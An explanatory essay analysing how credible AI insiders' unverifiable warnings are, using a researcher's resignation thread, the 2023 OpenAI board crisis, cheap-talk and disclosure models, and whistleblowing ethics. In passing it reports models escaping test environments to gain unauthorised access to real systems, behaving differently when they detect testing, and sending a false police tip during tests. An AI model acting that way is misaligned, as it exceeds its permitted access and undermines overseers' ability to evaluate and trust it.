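# Warnings about AI risk from insiders who cannot show their evidence: how credible are they?

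## What is an unverifiable warning, and why can't AI insiders show their evidence?

People who work at artificial intelligence (AI) companies sometimes tell the public that the technology is dangerous without showing what convinced them. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In seven posts on the social network X he accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), but almost none of those people could check whether Coxon was right. The next day Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with the posts and promised a bill to pause AI development.

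An insider here is a current or former employee of an AI company with access to information the public lacks. An unverifiable warning is one whose supporting evidence the audience cannot inspect. A verifiable warning comes with hard evidence, which the audience can check for itself, such as a document, a log or a repeatable test. Whether the speaker believes a warning (sincerity) is separate from whether it is true (accuracy), so knowing that an insider is sincere or holds a grudge is not enough to establish whether the warning is accurate.

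### What Coxon's thread offered

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at the two companies researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge quantities of text. He predicted that systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". He reported that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that executives who sound sensible in the press admit in private that they are afraid. On his account, many people at OpenAI do not grasp the stakes, while people at Anthropic do but carry on because they trust no one else to act responsibly. He wanted the companies to coordinate, perhaps with a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He did not call the safety work at either company fake, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling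 with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) restates his complaint that the work is inadequate to the pressure around it.

The thread contains no documents, test results or account of a particular decision that went wrong. The only event in it that an outsider could look up is the "Hugging Face attack", a cyber incident at a company that hosts AI models, which the press had covered in July, before Coxon posted. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also announced over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

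Coxon narrowed his claim in later interviews. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He had worked there for only four months and left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said on CNN that today's models scare him less than the idea of using AI to make AI more intelligent.

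Coxon's own words are mostly about what he expects and what his colleagues think, but some of the coverage presented them as a report of what he had seen. According to Fortune's headline, he quit "in alarm at what he saw" in three years at "the lab", though he spent most of those years at OpenAI. Mills ended by counting him among people warning about "what they saw".

### Observations, beliefs and forecasts

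A warning like this one makes three kinds of claim, which differ in what evidence could support them. An observation is something the insider saw or measured, such as a test result or a decision taken in a meeting. A report of belief describes what colleagues think. A forecast is a claim about the future. Coxon's thread and interviews contain all three, along with an overall judgement of the two companies that depends on them.

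| What Coxon said | Kind | What could back it |
|---|---|---|
| Models know when they are being tested | Observation | Test logs, or a repeat of the test by someone else |
| Senior people express fear in private | Report of belief | Messages or recordings, which would prove the fear and leave the danger open |
| Superhuman systems will come soon and could kill everyone | Forecast | Arguments and trends, but no record of the event itself |
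| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgement | Whatever supports the other statements |

Coxon's remark to Mills about testing is the closest he came to reporting something he had observed. He called the behaviour "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A company could publish logs in which a model's written reasoning mentions the test, and an outside laboratory could try to reproduce the behaviour. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) describes a case from a month later, in which Anthropic itself reported that Claude models had sent a false tip to police and filed visa forms during tests. If a departing employee had posted the same facts without evidence, they would have been an unverifiable warning. The company's report gives outsiders specific events to ask about and an author who must answer for them, although the company still chooses what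 goes into it.

Some warnings lack proof because they are forecasts, and no proof of them could exist yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), answered Coxon by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. As Stanciuc notes, this was a personal estimate. No file at Anthropic contains the correct number. The lack of a document is therefore not a sign that the speaker is hiding something or making it up, but it doesn't make the forecast more credible either. An insider's forecast is better than an informed outsider's only to the extent that it draws on private observations, so it is useful to ask what those observations are.

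The wording of a claim can also hide whether it can be checked. In 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks their employers were creating. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found a single specific complaint in the *New York Times* article that accompanied it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Company records could have settled whether the testing took place, but even records showing that it did would not disprove a claim about what some employees believed.

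### Why evidence stays inside

When a document does exist, the most common obstacle to sharing it is a contract. AI companies have employees sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign nondisparagement agreements, which forbid criticism even when it uses no secret information. The 2024 signatories said that such agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and Platformer offers this as one possible explanation of why the charges "feel so thin". After press reports about the agreements, OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous language. Insiders who break an agreement risk legal liability. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article by Katyal, Christopher Wylie was one of the few technology whistleblowers to take that risk. He revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested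 some 50 million Facebook profiles, and federal inquiries followed.

Trade secrecy would apply even without a contract. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, and at an AI company that can cover training methods, unreleased models and internal test results. Katyal observes that many algorithms are hard to scrutinize because they are proprietary, and that courts too often refuse criminal defendants the source code of software that helped convict them. An employee who wants to show the public a troubling test is in a weaker position than a defendant with a lawyer. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect people who post them on X, and much of what worries AI insiders breaks no law.

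Some evidence would help attackers. A convincing demonstration that a model can break into a bank's network would show how to break in. The insider can publish the conclusion without the method, but experts need the method to confirm it. Of the reasons for withholding evidence, this one is most clearly in the public's interest. A company that wants silence for other reasons can also use it as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its concern about attackers is sincere.

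The last reason is that details identify people. If twelve employees attended a meeting, an account of what someone said there narrows the possible sources to those twelve, and a company's access records may show who opened a particular file. Coxon signed his own name, so he had no anonymity to protect. But he attributed private fear to executives and senior researchers, and he could hardly have substantiated that without exposing them.

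Coxon gives none of these reasons in his thread. He never says that he has documents he may not show, so readers who suppose he is keeping a terrible secret are adding something he didn't claim. The signatories in 2024 did cite confidentiality. That explanation is hard to weigh because an employee with only a bad feeling could give it in the same words as one with a damning file.

### How far a warning should move an audience

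An audience that cannot check a warning can still roughly estimate how much to change its mind, using two quantities. The prior is the probability the audience gives to the danger before hearing the warning. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not.

An example with invented numbers shows how they combine. Suppose the audience thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI company faces a serious danger the public doesn't know about. If the danger is real, a sincere insider would warn with probability 0.6 rather than 1, because contracts, doubt and loyalty keep some people quiet. If the danger is not real, the same insider would still warn with probability 0.2, because honest people misread test results or become alarmed because their colleagues are. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.2, which is 3.

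Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. Counting companies gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such companies, 100 have a real danger and 60 of those produce a warning, while 900 have none and 180 of those produce a warning anyway, so 60 of the 240 warnings, or a quarter, are accurate. A warning from someone known to be sincere should therefore raise the audience's estimate from 10% to 25%, which still makes it three times as likely that there is no such danger. This calculation overstates the effect of a real warning, because real audiences do not know that the speaker is sincere.

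Silence is also evidence. In the same 1,000 companies, 40 real dangers and 720 imaginary ones produce no warning, so an audience that hears nothing should lower its estimate from 10% to about 5%. If confidentiality agreements frighten off half of the people who would have spoken, whether they are right or wrong, the chances of a warning fall to 0.3 and 0.1. The ratio is still 3, so a warning that gets out still raises the estimate to 25%, but silence now lowers it only to about 8%. On these assumptions, gagging employees does not make the remaining warnings less credible. It does make silence less reassuring, which is a problem for any company that wants the public to take comfort from the absence of complaints.

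A reader's final estimate depends heavily on their starting one. With the same likelihood ratio of 3, a sceptic who began at 1% ends near 3%, and a worried reader who began at 50% ends at 75%. Both are now more worried, but they still disagree about nearly everything that follows. Platformer expected the 2024 letter to move the two groups in opposite directions. It compared the letter to a Rorschach test, in which people who already feared AI would find support and sceptics would find more ammunition against the "doomers". The sceptics' reaction would make sense only if a warning without details were more probable when there is no danger than when there is one. That could be true if a real danger would normally leave documents that somebody would manage to get out, but this is a poor argument when the warning is a forecast about machines that do not yet exist.

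The figure of 3 also depends on the kind of warning, because it rests on the assumption that inside access helps the insider tell a real danger from an imaginary one. That is plausible for a test result but much less clear for a prediction about the end of the decade. If access helps little, the two probabilities move closer together and the ratio falls towards 1, at which point a warning gives no reason to change one's estimate of the danger.

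### Whether to speak without documents

Insiders who speak without documents risk being disbelieved, but publishing the documents may get them sued or help attackers. Staying silent may leave the public exposed. Philosophers who write about whistleblowing have long disagreed about what a person in this position owes the public, and part of their disagreement is about proof.

The best-known rule for going public is Richard De George's, written for engineers and other workers in large corporations. As Lee reproduces it in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, workers are permitted to go public about the safety of a product if the harm is serious, they have told their superiors, and they have then exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors. They are obliged to go public if they also have "documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that they are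 right and the company's policy is wrong, and if there is strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

An insider with no documents therefore may speak but has no duty to. The answer is less obvious for an insider who has documents but cannot publish them. De George's wording requires the worker to have the evidence but doesn't require showing it, so a sealed file could satisfy that condition. The other condition would then fail, because a public that cannot see the file has little reason to act to prevent the harm. No document could convince an impartial observer that a company's policy will prove fatal in 2030, so under this rule someone whose fear rests entirely on a forecast could never have a duty to voice it, however well founded the fear.

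Michael Davis thinks the rule misdescribes whistleblowers. His *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) describes "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule". *On complicity theory* (Kline, 2006) groups these exceptions under the names burden, missing harm and failure. The received theory starts from a general duty to prevent serious harm when one can do so with little sacrifice, yet whistleblowers commonly lose their careers. Some reveal wrongs that do not threaten harm in any ordinary sense, and often they prevent nothing. Davis's test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger and testified to the presidential commission after it had broken apart and killed its crew. His testimony came too late to save them but could keep a false account out of the record.

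Davis bases the duty to blow the whistle on complicity, whereas De George bases it on preventing harm. On Davis's theory, employees must speak when they justifiably believe that their organisation is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it if they keep quiet. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, a textbook summary, classes this as a view about the distribution of guilt, in contrast to views that justify whistleblowing by the harm it prevents. Davis's standard of evidence is also very different, because a justified belief can rest on things the employee saw and cannot reproduce. The duty can therefore apply even when the employee has no documents that would persuade a stranger, and whether or not the warning succeeds.

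Kline defends the received view and argues that Davis's paradoxes come from misreading it, or from misreading cases such as Challenger. Kline's main objection is that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers despite the damage to companies, their workers and their shareholders. The public protects whistleblowers because it wants to learn about dangers, not because it has any particular interest in an engineer's clean conscience. That seems right about the audience's interest, and it explains why an audience will keep asking for proof even from someone who had a duty to speak without it. But it doesn't show that Davis is wrong about the speaker. Boisjoly's case can't settle the question of proof either, because he had a July 1985 memo in which he had warned his managers that a failure of the rocket's seals could cost lives.

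Coxon fits neither theory neatly. He offered no documents, so De George would have let him choose whether to speak out, provided he had first raised his concerns within the company. The thread does not say whether he did. Under Davis's theory, his work counts heavily towards a duty to speak out, because pretraining research goes directly into the models he fears and stays there after he resigns. But Davis requires a justified belief in present wrongdoing, and Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. The case for a duty then depends on whether joining the race is itself a serious wrong, a moral judgement that leaked files could not settle.

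The two rules would also lead to different warnings reaching the public. If insiders spoke only when they had the documents De George requires, fewer mistaken warnings would get out, and the 0.2 in the example would fall. The 0.6 would fall too, because dangers that leave no documents would go unreported. If everyone with a justified belief spoke, as Davis would have it, the public would hear about more of the real dangers, along with more mistaken warnings from people who had good reasons for them.

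## Why does a claim without evidence carry so little weight?

The estimate of 25% assumed a sincere insider, but someone who wants a pause in AI development has a reason to post a warning whether or not the tests at work look bad. If that person is equally likely to post in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1, and an audience that began at 10% should stay at 10%. Economists call a message like this cheap talk because the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. How much the receiver can learn from it depends on how far the sender's wishes differ from the receiver's.

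### How bias blurs a message

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model of cheap talk, in which an informed sender says something to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender can say anything, true or false.

The textbook case, which Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, solves for a manager talking to shareholders, carries over to a warning about AI. Let m be the size of the danger on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely as far as the audience knows. The insider observes m. The audience then chooses a response y, where 0 means carrying on as usual and 1 means halting AI development. The two sides value the outcome as follows:

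audience's payoff = −(y − m)²

insider's payoff = −(y − (m + b))²

The audience does best when its response matches the danger. The insider wants the response to be higher by b, the bias, and both sides know b. With b = 0.05, an insider who sees a danger of 0.50 wants a response of 0.55.

Even this small bias makes exact reports uninformative. If the audience took numbers at face value, an insider who saw 0.50 would report 0.55. The audience would learn to subtract 0.05, the insider would add another 0.05 to compensate, and the numbers would soon mean nothing. A biased speaker can still convey something, though, because a message need not have a precise meaning (Farrell and Rabin, 1996, *Cheap Talk*). If the audience hears every report as one of a few broad ranges, the insider can exaggerate only by moving to a higher range, which may be a bigger exaggeration than the insider wants.

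The ranges follow from two conditions. The audience, knowing only that the danger lies somewhere in a range, responds with the midpoint. An insider who sees a danger exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, or the border would shift. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the borders, these conditions give

aᵢ₊₁ = 2aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ + 4b

which means that each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.05 the ranges grow by 0.2 at each step. Three of them fit on the scale: if the lowest has width w, then w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1, so w is 0.133 and the borders fall at 0.133 and 0.467. Four ranges don't fit, because the steps alone would use up 1.2. The insider therefore has three messages, roughly "low", "middling" and "high", and the audience responds to them with 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73.

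No insider gains by lying about these ranges. For example, an insider who sees a danger of 0.40 would like a response of 0.45. The truthful message produces a response of 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, and the alarming one produces 0.73, which is 0.28 too high, so the insider tells the truth.

The ranges get wider as the danger rises. An insider who wants extra alarm has no motive to understate a danger, so the audience can take "low" almost literally. "High" covers more than half the scale, so an insider who sees a danger of 0.5 and one who sees certain catastrophe send the same message. They get the same response, which is too strong for the first danger and too weak for the catastrophe. A larger bias makes this mismatch worse.

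| Bias b | Messages possible | Dangers that share the most alarming message | Response to that message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |

An audience that hears nothing responds with 0.50, the average danger. If the insider's bias is 0.20, the most alarming message available raises that response only to 0.55. At a bias of 0.25, the lowest range shrinks to nothing, and the insider's message no longer changes the response.

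The insider is also worse off when the messages are imprecise. At b = 0.05 the three messages remove about 81% of the audience's uncertainty, measured as variance, and Jiang shows that both sides would prefer to remove more. An insider with a small bias and a true, extreme warning would therefore gladly give up the freedom to exaggerate, but cannot do so with words alone.

### When free talk works

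Farrell and Rabin argue that unsupported talk can be credible, against economists who dismiss it all on the ground that nobody has an incentive to tell the truth. Even when lying carries no direct penalty, listeners act on what they are told, and a speaker may care a good deal about what they do. In their example, a company called Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and only the applicant, Sally, knows her own ability. If high ability would leave her bored in the easy job and low ability would leave her stressed in the demanding one, she has reason to tell the truth, and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, her claim to high ability is worthless, because she would make it anyway.

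The credibility of a claim without evidence depends on whether the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A warning about AI meets this condition if the insider would want the public to be alarmed only if the danger were real. That is plausible for many AI researchers, who took their jobs because they expected the technology to do a lot of good and would regard a needless halt as a serious loss. It is less plausible for someone who opposes the technology on other grounds or wants a rival company to slow down.

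In the running example, the audience's confidence in the claim reaches at most 25%, even when the speaker and the audience have exactly the same interests. Shared interests remove doubt about the speaker's sincerity, but a sincere insider could still have misread a test.

In theory, an audience may also ignore every warning. If listeners treat all warnings as noise, speakers have no reason to choose their words carefully, and listeners are then right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Every cheap talk model has one. Farrell and Rabin call it absurd when speaker and listener have the same interests. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin also say that people seem to lie less, and doubt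 each other less, than game theory suggests they should. If so, the table is too pessimistic about ordinary honest people.

Even a speaker who always wants more alarm can sometimes make a believable comparison. Wolitzky's MIT lecture *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good sells, so "this one is better" is believable even though "both are excellent" isn't, and the comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, an insider whom the public suspects of always wanting more alarm could be worth hearing on which danger is worse. Coxon's remark that today's models scare him less than using AI to make AI more intelligent is such a comparison. But Wolitzky doubts that the result survives if the seller even slightly prefers to sell one of the goods, and AI insiders often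 want one danger to get more attention than the others.

### Why an audience reads missing evidence as bad news

An insider who can show a document is in a different position, because they can withhold it but can't easily change what it says. In the simplest models of such evidence, the informed person ends up revealing everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why, using the example of a seller whose boxes hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The law forbids the seller to lie but allows silence. A buyer who sees an unlabeled box should conclude that it is empty, since a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. A box marked "at least six" must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The seller foresees this reasoning and writes the true number.

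Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misreport them. The buyer's best strategy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. Disclosure can happen in several steps. Smith's Stanford lecture *Voluntary Disclosure; Product Markets* gives an example in which students' grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and at first only those above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by speaking up. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, and the next group speaks. In the end, only a student with a 2.0 has nothing to gain by revealing it.

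Sceptics apply the same reasoning to AI insiders, arguing that if the models were really so dangerous, somebody would have shown the public the tests. The argument is sound if an insider can publish a damning test result without suffering much for it. Milgrom's conditions are that the person with the evidence loses nothing by disclosing it and that the decision-maker can tell when something is being held back. Neither holds for an employee of an AI company.

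The first condition fails because publishing may bring a lawsuit. Smith describes a model, going back to Robert Verrecchia, in which showing evidence costs the speaker a fixed amount c, so speakers show only evidence strong enough to be worth the cost. If the strength of evidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c is 0.2, speakers hide everything below 0.4. An audience that sees no evidence can conclude only that the speaker doesn't have very strong evidence.

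Smith mentions the common criticism that the cost of disclosure in this model should depend on the information disclosed. For AI insiders it surely does, since a working attack on a bank's network is both very convincing and very harmful to publish. The most serious evidence might then stay secret while moderately serious evidence gets published, the opposite of what the model predicts.

### Speakers who cannot show what they have

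*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explored why managers keep quiet even when speaking would cost their firms nothing. In the version that Smith teaches, a manager has no news with some probability p, and a manager with no news can't prove it. Investors who see no announcement don't know whether the manager has bad news or none. They give what Jiang calls a "benefit of doubt", which managers with bad news can use by staying quiet.

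The size of the benefit depends on p, the share of managers who have no news. Suppose that the news runs evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with an average of 0.5. If p is 0.1, investors value a silent firm at 0.24, and managers with news worse than that stay silent. If p is 0.5, they value it at 0.41. If every manager had news, investors would value a silent firm at 0, as with Grossman's unlabelled box. Smith notes that the argument works equally well if some managers have news but no credible way to convey it, which is the position of an insider bound by a confidentiality agreement.

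In the running example of 1,000 companies, insiders give 60 accurate warnings and 180 mistaken ones. Suppose that 40 of the 60 accurate warnings come from insiders who hold a document that would prove the danger, while the mistaken insiders have no such document because there is no real danger to prove. If everyone with a document could publish it, 40 warnings would come with proof and 200 without, and only 20 of those 200 would be accurate. That is 10%, the same as the audience's estimate before any warning, so it would be right to ignore an undocumented warning. If half of the insiders with documents could publish them, 40 of the 220 undocumented warnings would be accurate, or 18%. If none could, the figure would return to 25%.

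When insiders must keep their evidence confidential, the audience cannot tell those who have proof from those who have none, so it can only give every undocumented warning the same middling weight. Insiders with proof, whom the audience would otherwise believe almost completely, lose credibility, and those without it gain some. The mistaken insiders in this example are sincere, but a bluffer can gain credibility the same way by saying that the lawyers forbid publication.

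The same reasoning applies to the companies. A falsely accused company could publish test results that refute the accusation, so its silence would look damning if nothing prevented it from publishing them. But trade secrecy and security give the company a believable excuse too, so its silence proves little. Companies do sometimes volunteer bad news, as Anthropic did when it described its models' false tip to police. Smith reports that managers disclose bad news more often than models based on this reasoning can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for being forthcoming or may fear lawsuits if they delay.

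### How well the models fit AI insiders

The cheap talk model has one receiver, while Coxon's thread reached senators, investors, competitors and a hundred million strangers. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, extend the model to two receivers and find that a sender who can tell each of them something useful in private can also tell them something useful in public. So an insider's choice to post on X instead of writing privately to a regulator is not by itself a reason to treat the message as empty. However, the result concerns only whether any information gets through, and a public message may still convey less than a private one.

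The model fits AI warnings even less well in assuming that the receiver knows b, the sender's bias, because audiences of these warnings disagree about it. One reader thinks that Coxon wants what the public wants and another that he dislikes his former employers, so they use different rows of the table to interpret the same sentence. Jiang describes a related study by Morgan and Stocken of stock analysts, some of whom share investors' interests while others want to raise a share price. When investors can't tell which kind they are hearing, analysts can convey bad news credibly but not good news. For an insider who may be biased towards alarm, the reverse holds, and reassuring statements are more credible. On this reasoning, Coxon's most believable statement is that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Equally, an admission of danger from a company's spokesperson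 should count for more than the same words from its critics.

Insiders share the public's interest in preventing AI from killing everyone, but this does not guarantee a small b, because b measures disagreement about the response. People who agree completely on the danger can still disagree about what to do. An insider who cares a great deal about distant generations may want a ten-year halt at a level of risk for which most voters would accept only a few new safety rules. The public then has some reason to discount the insider's description of the danger.

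Forecasts fit the model worst. The sender in the model has observed m and chooses only whether to report it honestly, whereas a forecast like Hubinger's mixes private observations with general views about technology. Grossman distinguishes a seller who states a diamond's weight, which any third party can check, from a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague for anyone to verify. Most of Coxon's thread is closer to the doctor's claim.

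Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove, roughly, that when two people disagree because they started from different priors, each expects better information to move the other towards their own view, on average. An insider who puts the danger at 50% should expect published tests to worry a sceptic who puts it at 1%, and the sceptic should expect the same tests to calm the insider. If both are sincere, and nothing else stands in the way, both should want the tests published. So even an audience that can't judge the forecast can notice whether the insider resists having anyone test the claim, which, without a legal or security reason, is odd behaviour for someone who believes it.

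### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its public statement said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. By the following Tuesday night, Altman had agreed to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Only one of the directors who dismissed him, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was also an employee, but all of them were in the position of an insider with an unverifiable warning, because they had private information and the staff, investors and public had to decide whether to believe them.

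OpenAI's staff reasoned much as Milgrom's buyer does. Over the weekend an executive told them in a memo that the board's decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. They complained in the letter that the directors had never provided "any written evidence" despite many requests.

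The independent directors had written evidence. In a deposition made public in 2025, taken for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Its screenshots had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), the directors kept quiet partly to avoid exposing Murati as a source. Murati and Sutskever both signed the staff letter, Sutskever after publicly regretting his part in the dismissal. An employee reading the letter that weekend had no way to know whether the board had any evidence.

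Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave the specifics in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. After she published a research paper he disliked, she said, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. By her account, two executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust him, described what they called psychological abuse and handed over screenshots. Toner said the board kept its plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine it if he had found out.

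Some of these claims are easier for an outsider to check than others. Regulatory filings showed who owned the fund, but the conversations with other directors remain Toner's word against Altman's. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, had reviewed the dismissal and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This rebuttal was also hard to check, because OpenAI published only a summary of the review. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its authority, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

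The lack of evidence is only one explanation for the reversal, and perhaps not the main one. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that deal in doubt. Microsoft had offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him, so the threat to leave was believable and the signatories risked little by making it. Toner said staff heard that the only choices were Altman's return or the company's destruction, and that some feared retaliation if they didn't support him. People in that position might have signed the letter even if they had read the whole memo.

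Emmett Shear's response is a clearer test of whether the missing evidence mattered. The board had hired him as interim chief executive that Sunday, so he had no long-standing loyalty to Altman and owed his new job to the directors. Bloomberg reported that he too planned to leave unless the board could document its reasons. Altman had been back in charge for six months when Toner gave some of those reasons, and he kept the job.

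## Why are AI insiders' warnings heard as marketing or grievance?

People who cannot examine the evidence for a warning tend to examine the person who gives it, and every AI insider has some motive that a critic can object to. Coxon's resignation is an unusually clear example, because someone who had resigned and someone who had not made much the same claim on the same night. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the posts with their times. Eighty-three minutes after Coxon's first post, Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and said he shared the fear.

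Critics found a reason to doubt each of them. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Coxon he was surprised that anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". That objection doesn't apply to Hubinger, who leads a research team. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took his post for either a communications blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing", weeks before a share listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

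Critics suspect other insiders too, whether they stay or leave. They suspect current employees of promoting the product, since they draw a salary and often own shares. Former employees have usually left because they were unhappy about something, so critics suspect a grudge, a wish for attention, or loyalty to a competitor or a cause. Critics also say that junior staff know too little and senior staff profit too much to be believed.

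This can happen without any critic being unfair. Bremmer did not accuse Hubinger of marketing, and people who did may have thought Coxon honest. But if every possible speaker attracts some objection, an objection to this one tells the audience very little. Likelihood ratios apply to objections as well as to warnings, so if critics would question an insider's motives equally often whether or not the danger is real, their doing so is no evidence either way.

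### What suspicion does to the estimate

In the running example, doubt about a speaker's motive makes a warning much weaker evidence. Suppose that half of potential speakers are sincere and, as before, warn with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. The other half are promoters, who warn whatever they have seen. Among 1,000 companies, the 100 with a real danger now produce 80 warnings (30 from sincere insiders and 50 from promoters), and the 900 without one produce 540 (90 and 450). So 80 of the 620 warnings are accurate, and a warning should raise the audience's estimate of the risk from 10% to about 13%. If the audience knew the speaker was sincere, the estimate should rise to 25%.

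An audience certain that it was hearing a promoter would disregard the warning and keep its estimate of the danger at 10%. It would have no reason to go lower, because proof of a bad motive does not show that the danger is imaginary.

An attack on the substance can, because a critic who argues that AI could not kill everyone disputes the 10%, and one who argues that insiders have no way of knowing disputes the gap between 0.6 and 0.2. Sceptics often attack motive and substance in the same article, and the criticism of substance usually deserves more attention.

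### Whether fear sells

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, is among the most powerful people to call such warnings marketing. Berrien reports in *AI Insiders Reveal The Nightmare Scenario Keeping Them Up At Night* that Sacks had earlier dismissed Anthropic's safety alerts as a "sales pitch" and a "scare tactic" meant to hype its products.

In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the security researcher Hamiel (2026) describes how warnings of human extinction are supposed to work as a pitch to investors. An AI that could wipe out humanity must be powerful, and investors pay for powerful AI. He calls this the "human extinction humble brag". He thinks competition spreads it, because if Altman says that OpenAI's models could end humanity and Amodei doesn't say the same of Anthropic's, people will conclude that OpenAI has the better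 models. He also finds it telling that the companies did not try to silence Coxon or argue with him.

The timing also adds to the suspicion. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, remarks that the subject returned to the news just as AI companies were about to go public and their products were taking off.

Yet the warnings drew some reactions that a company would not want from its marketing. Sacks himself called for a freeze on Anthropic's listing until someone had investigated the "whistleblower" claims. His position is consistent, because investors are being misled if the claims are false and need to know if they are true. Senator Chris Murphy described the companies as being in a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Senator Ted Cruz, who wants the United States to beat China in AI, called Coxon's words "scary as hell".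 According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the companies were "in full panic" about public opinion before Anthropic's insiders had spoken. US securities law also restricts what a company may say to promote its shares before an offering, so an employee who posted hype on Anthropic's behalf would have created a legal problem for it.

A warning that frightens voters may also attract investors. The behaviour of other technology companies is useful evidence on this, because if talk of extinction made money, their leaders should have been the keenest to talk about it. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, reviewed the public statements of the industry's leaders in late 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Only Elon Musk had said outright that AI could end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level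 AI arriving soon, Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the fear "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

The same essay recounts a private meeting, with no public audience to impress. Cade Metz reports in his book *Genius Makers* that Mark Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. At least one chief executive, then, thought the fear was bad for business.

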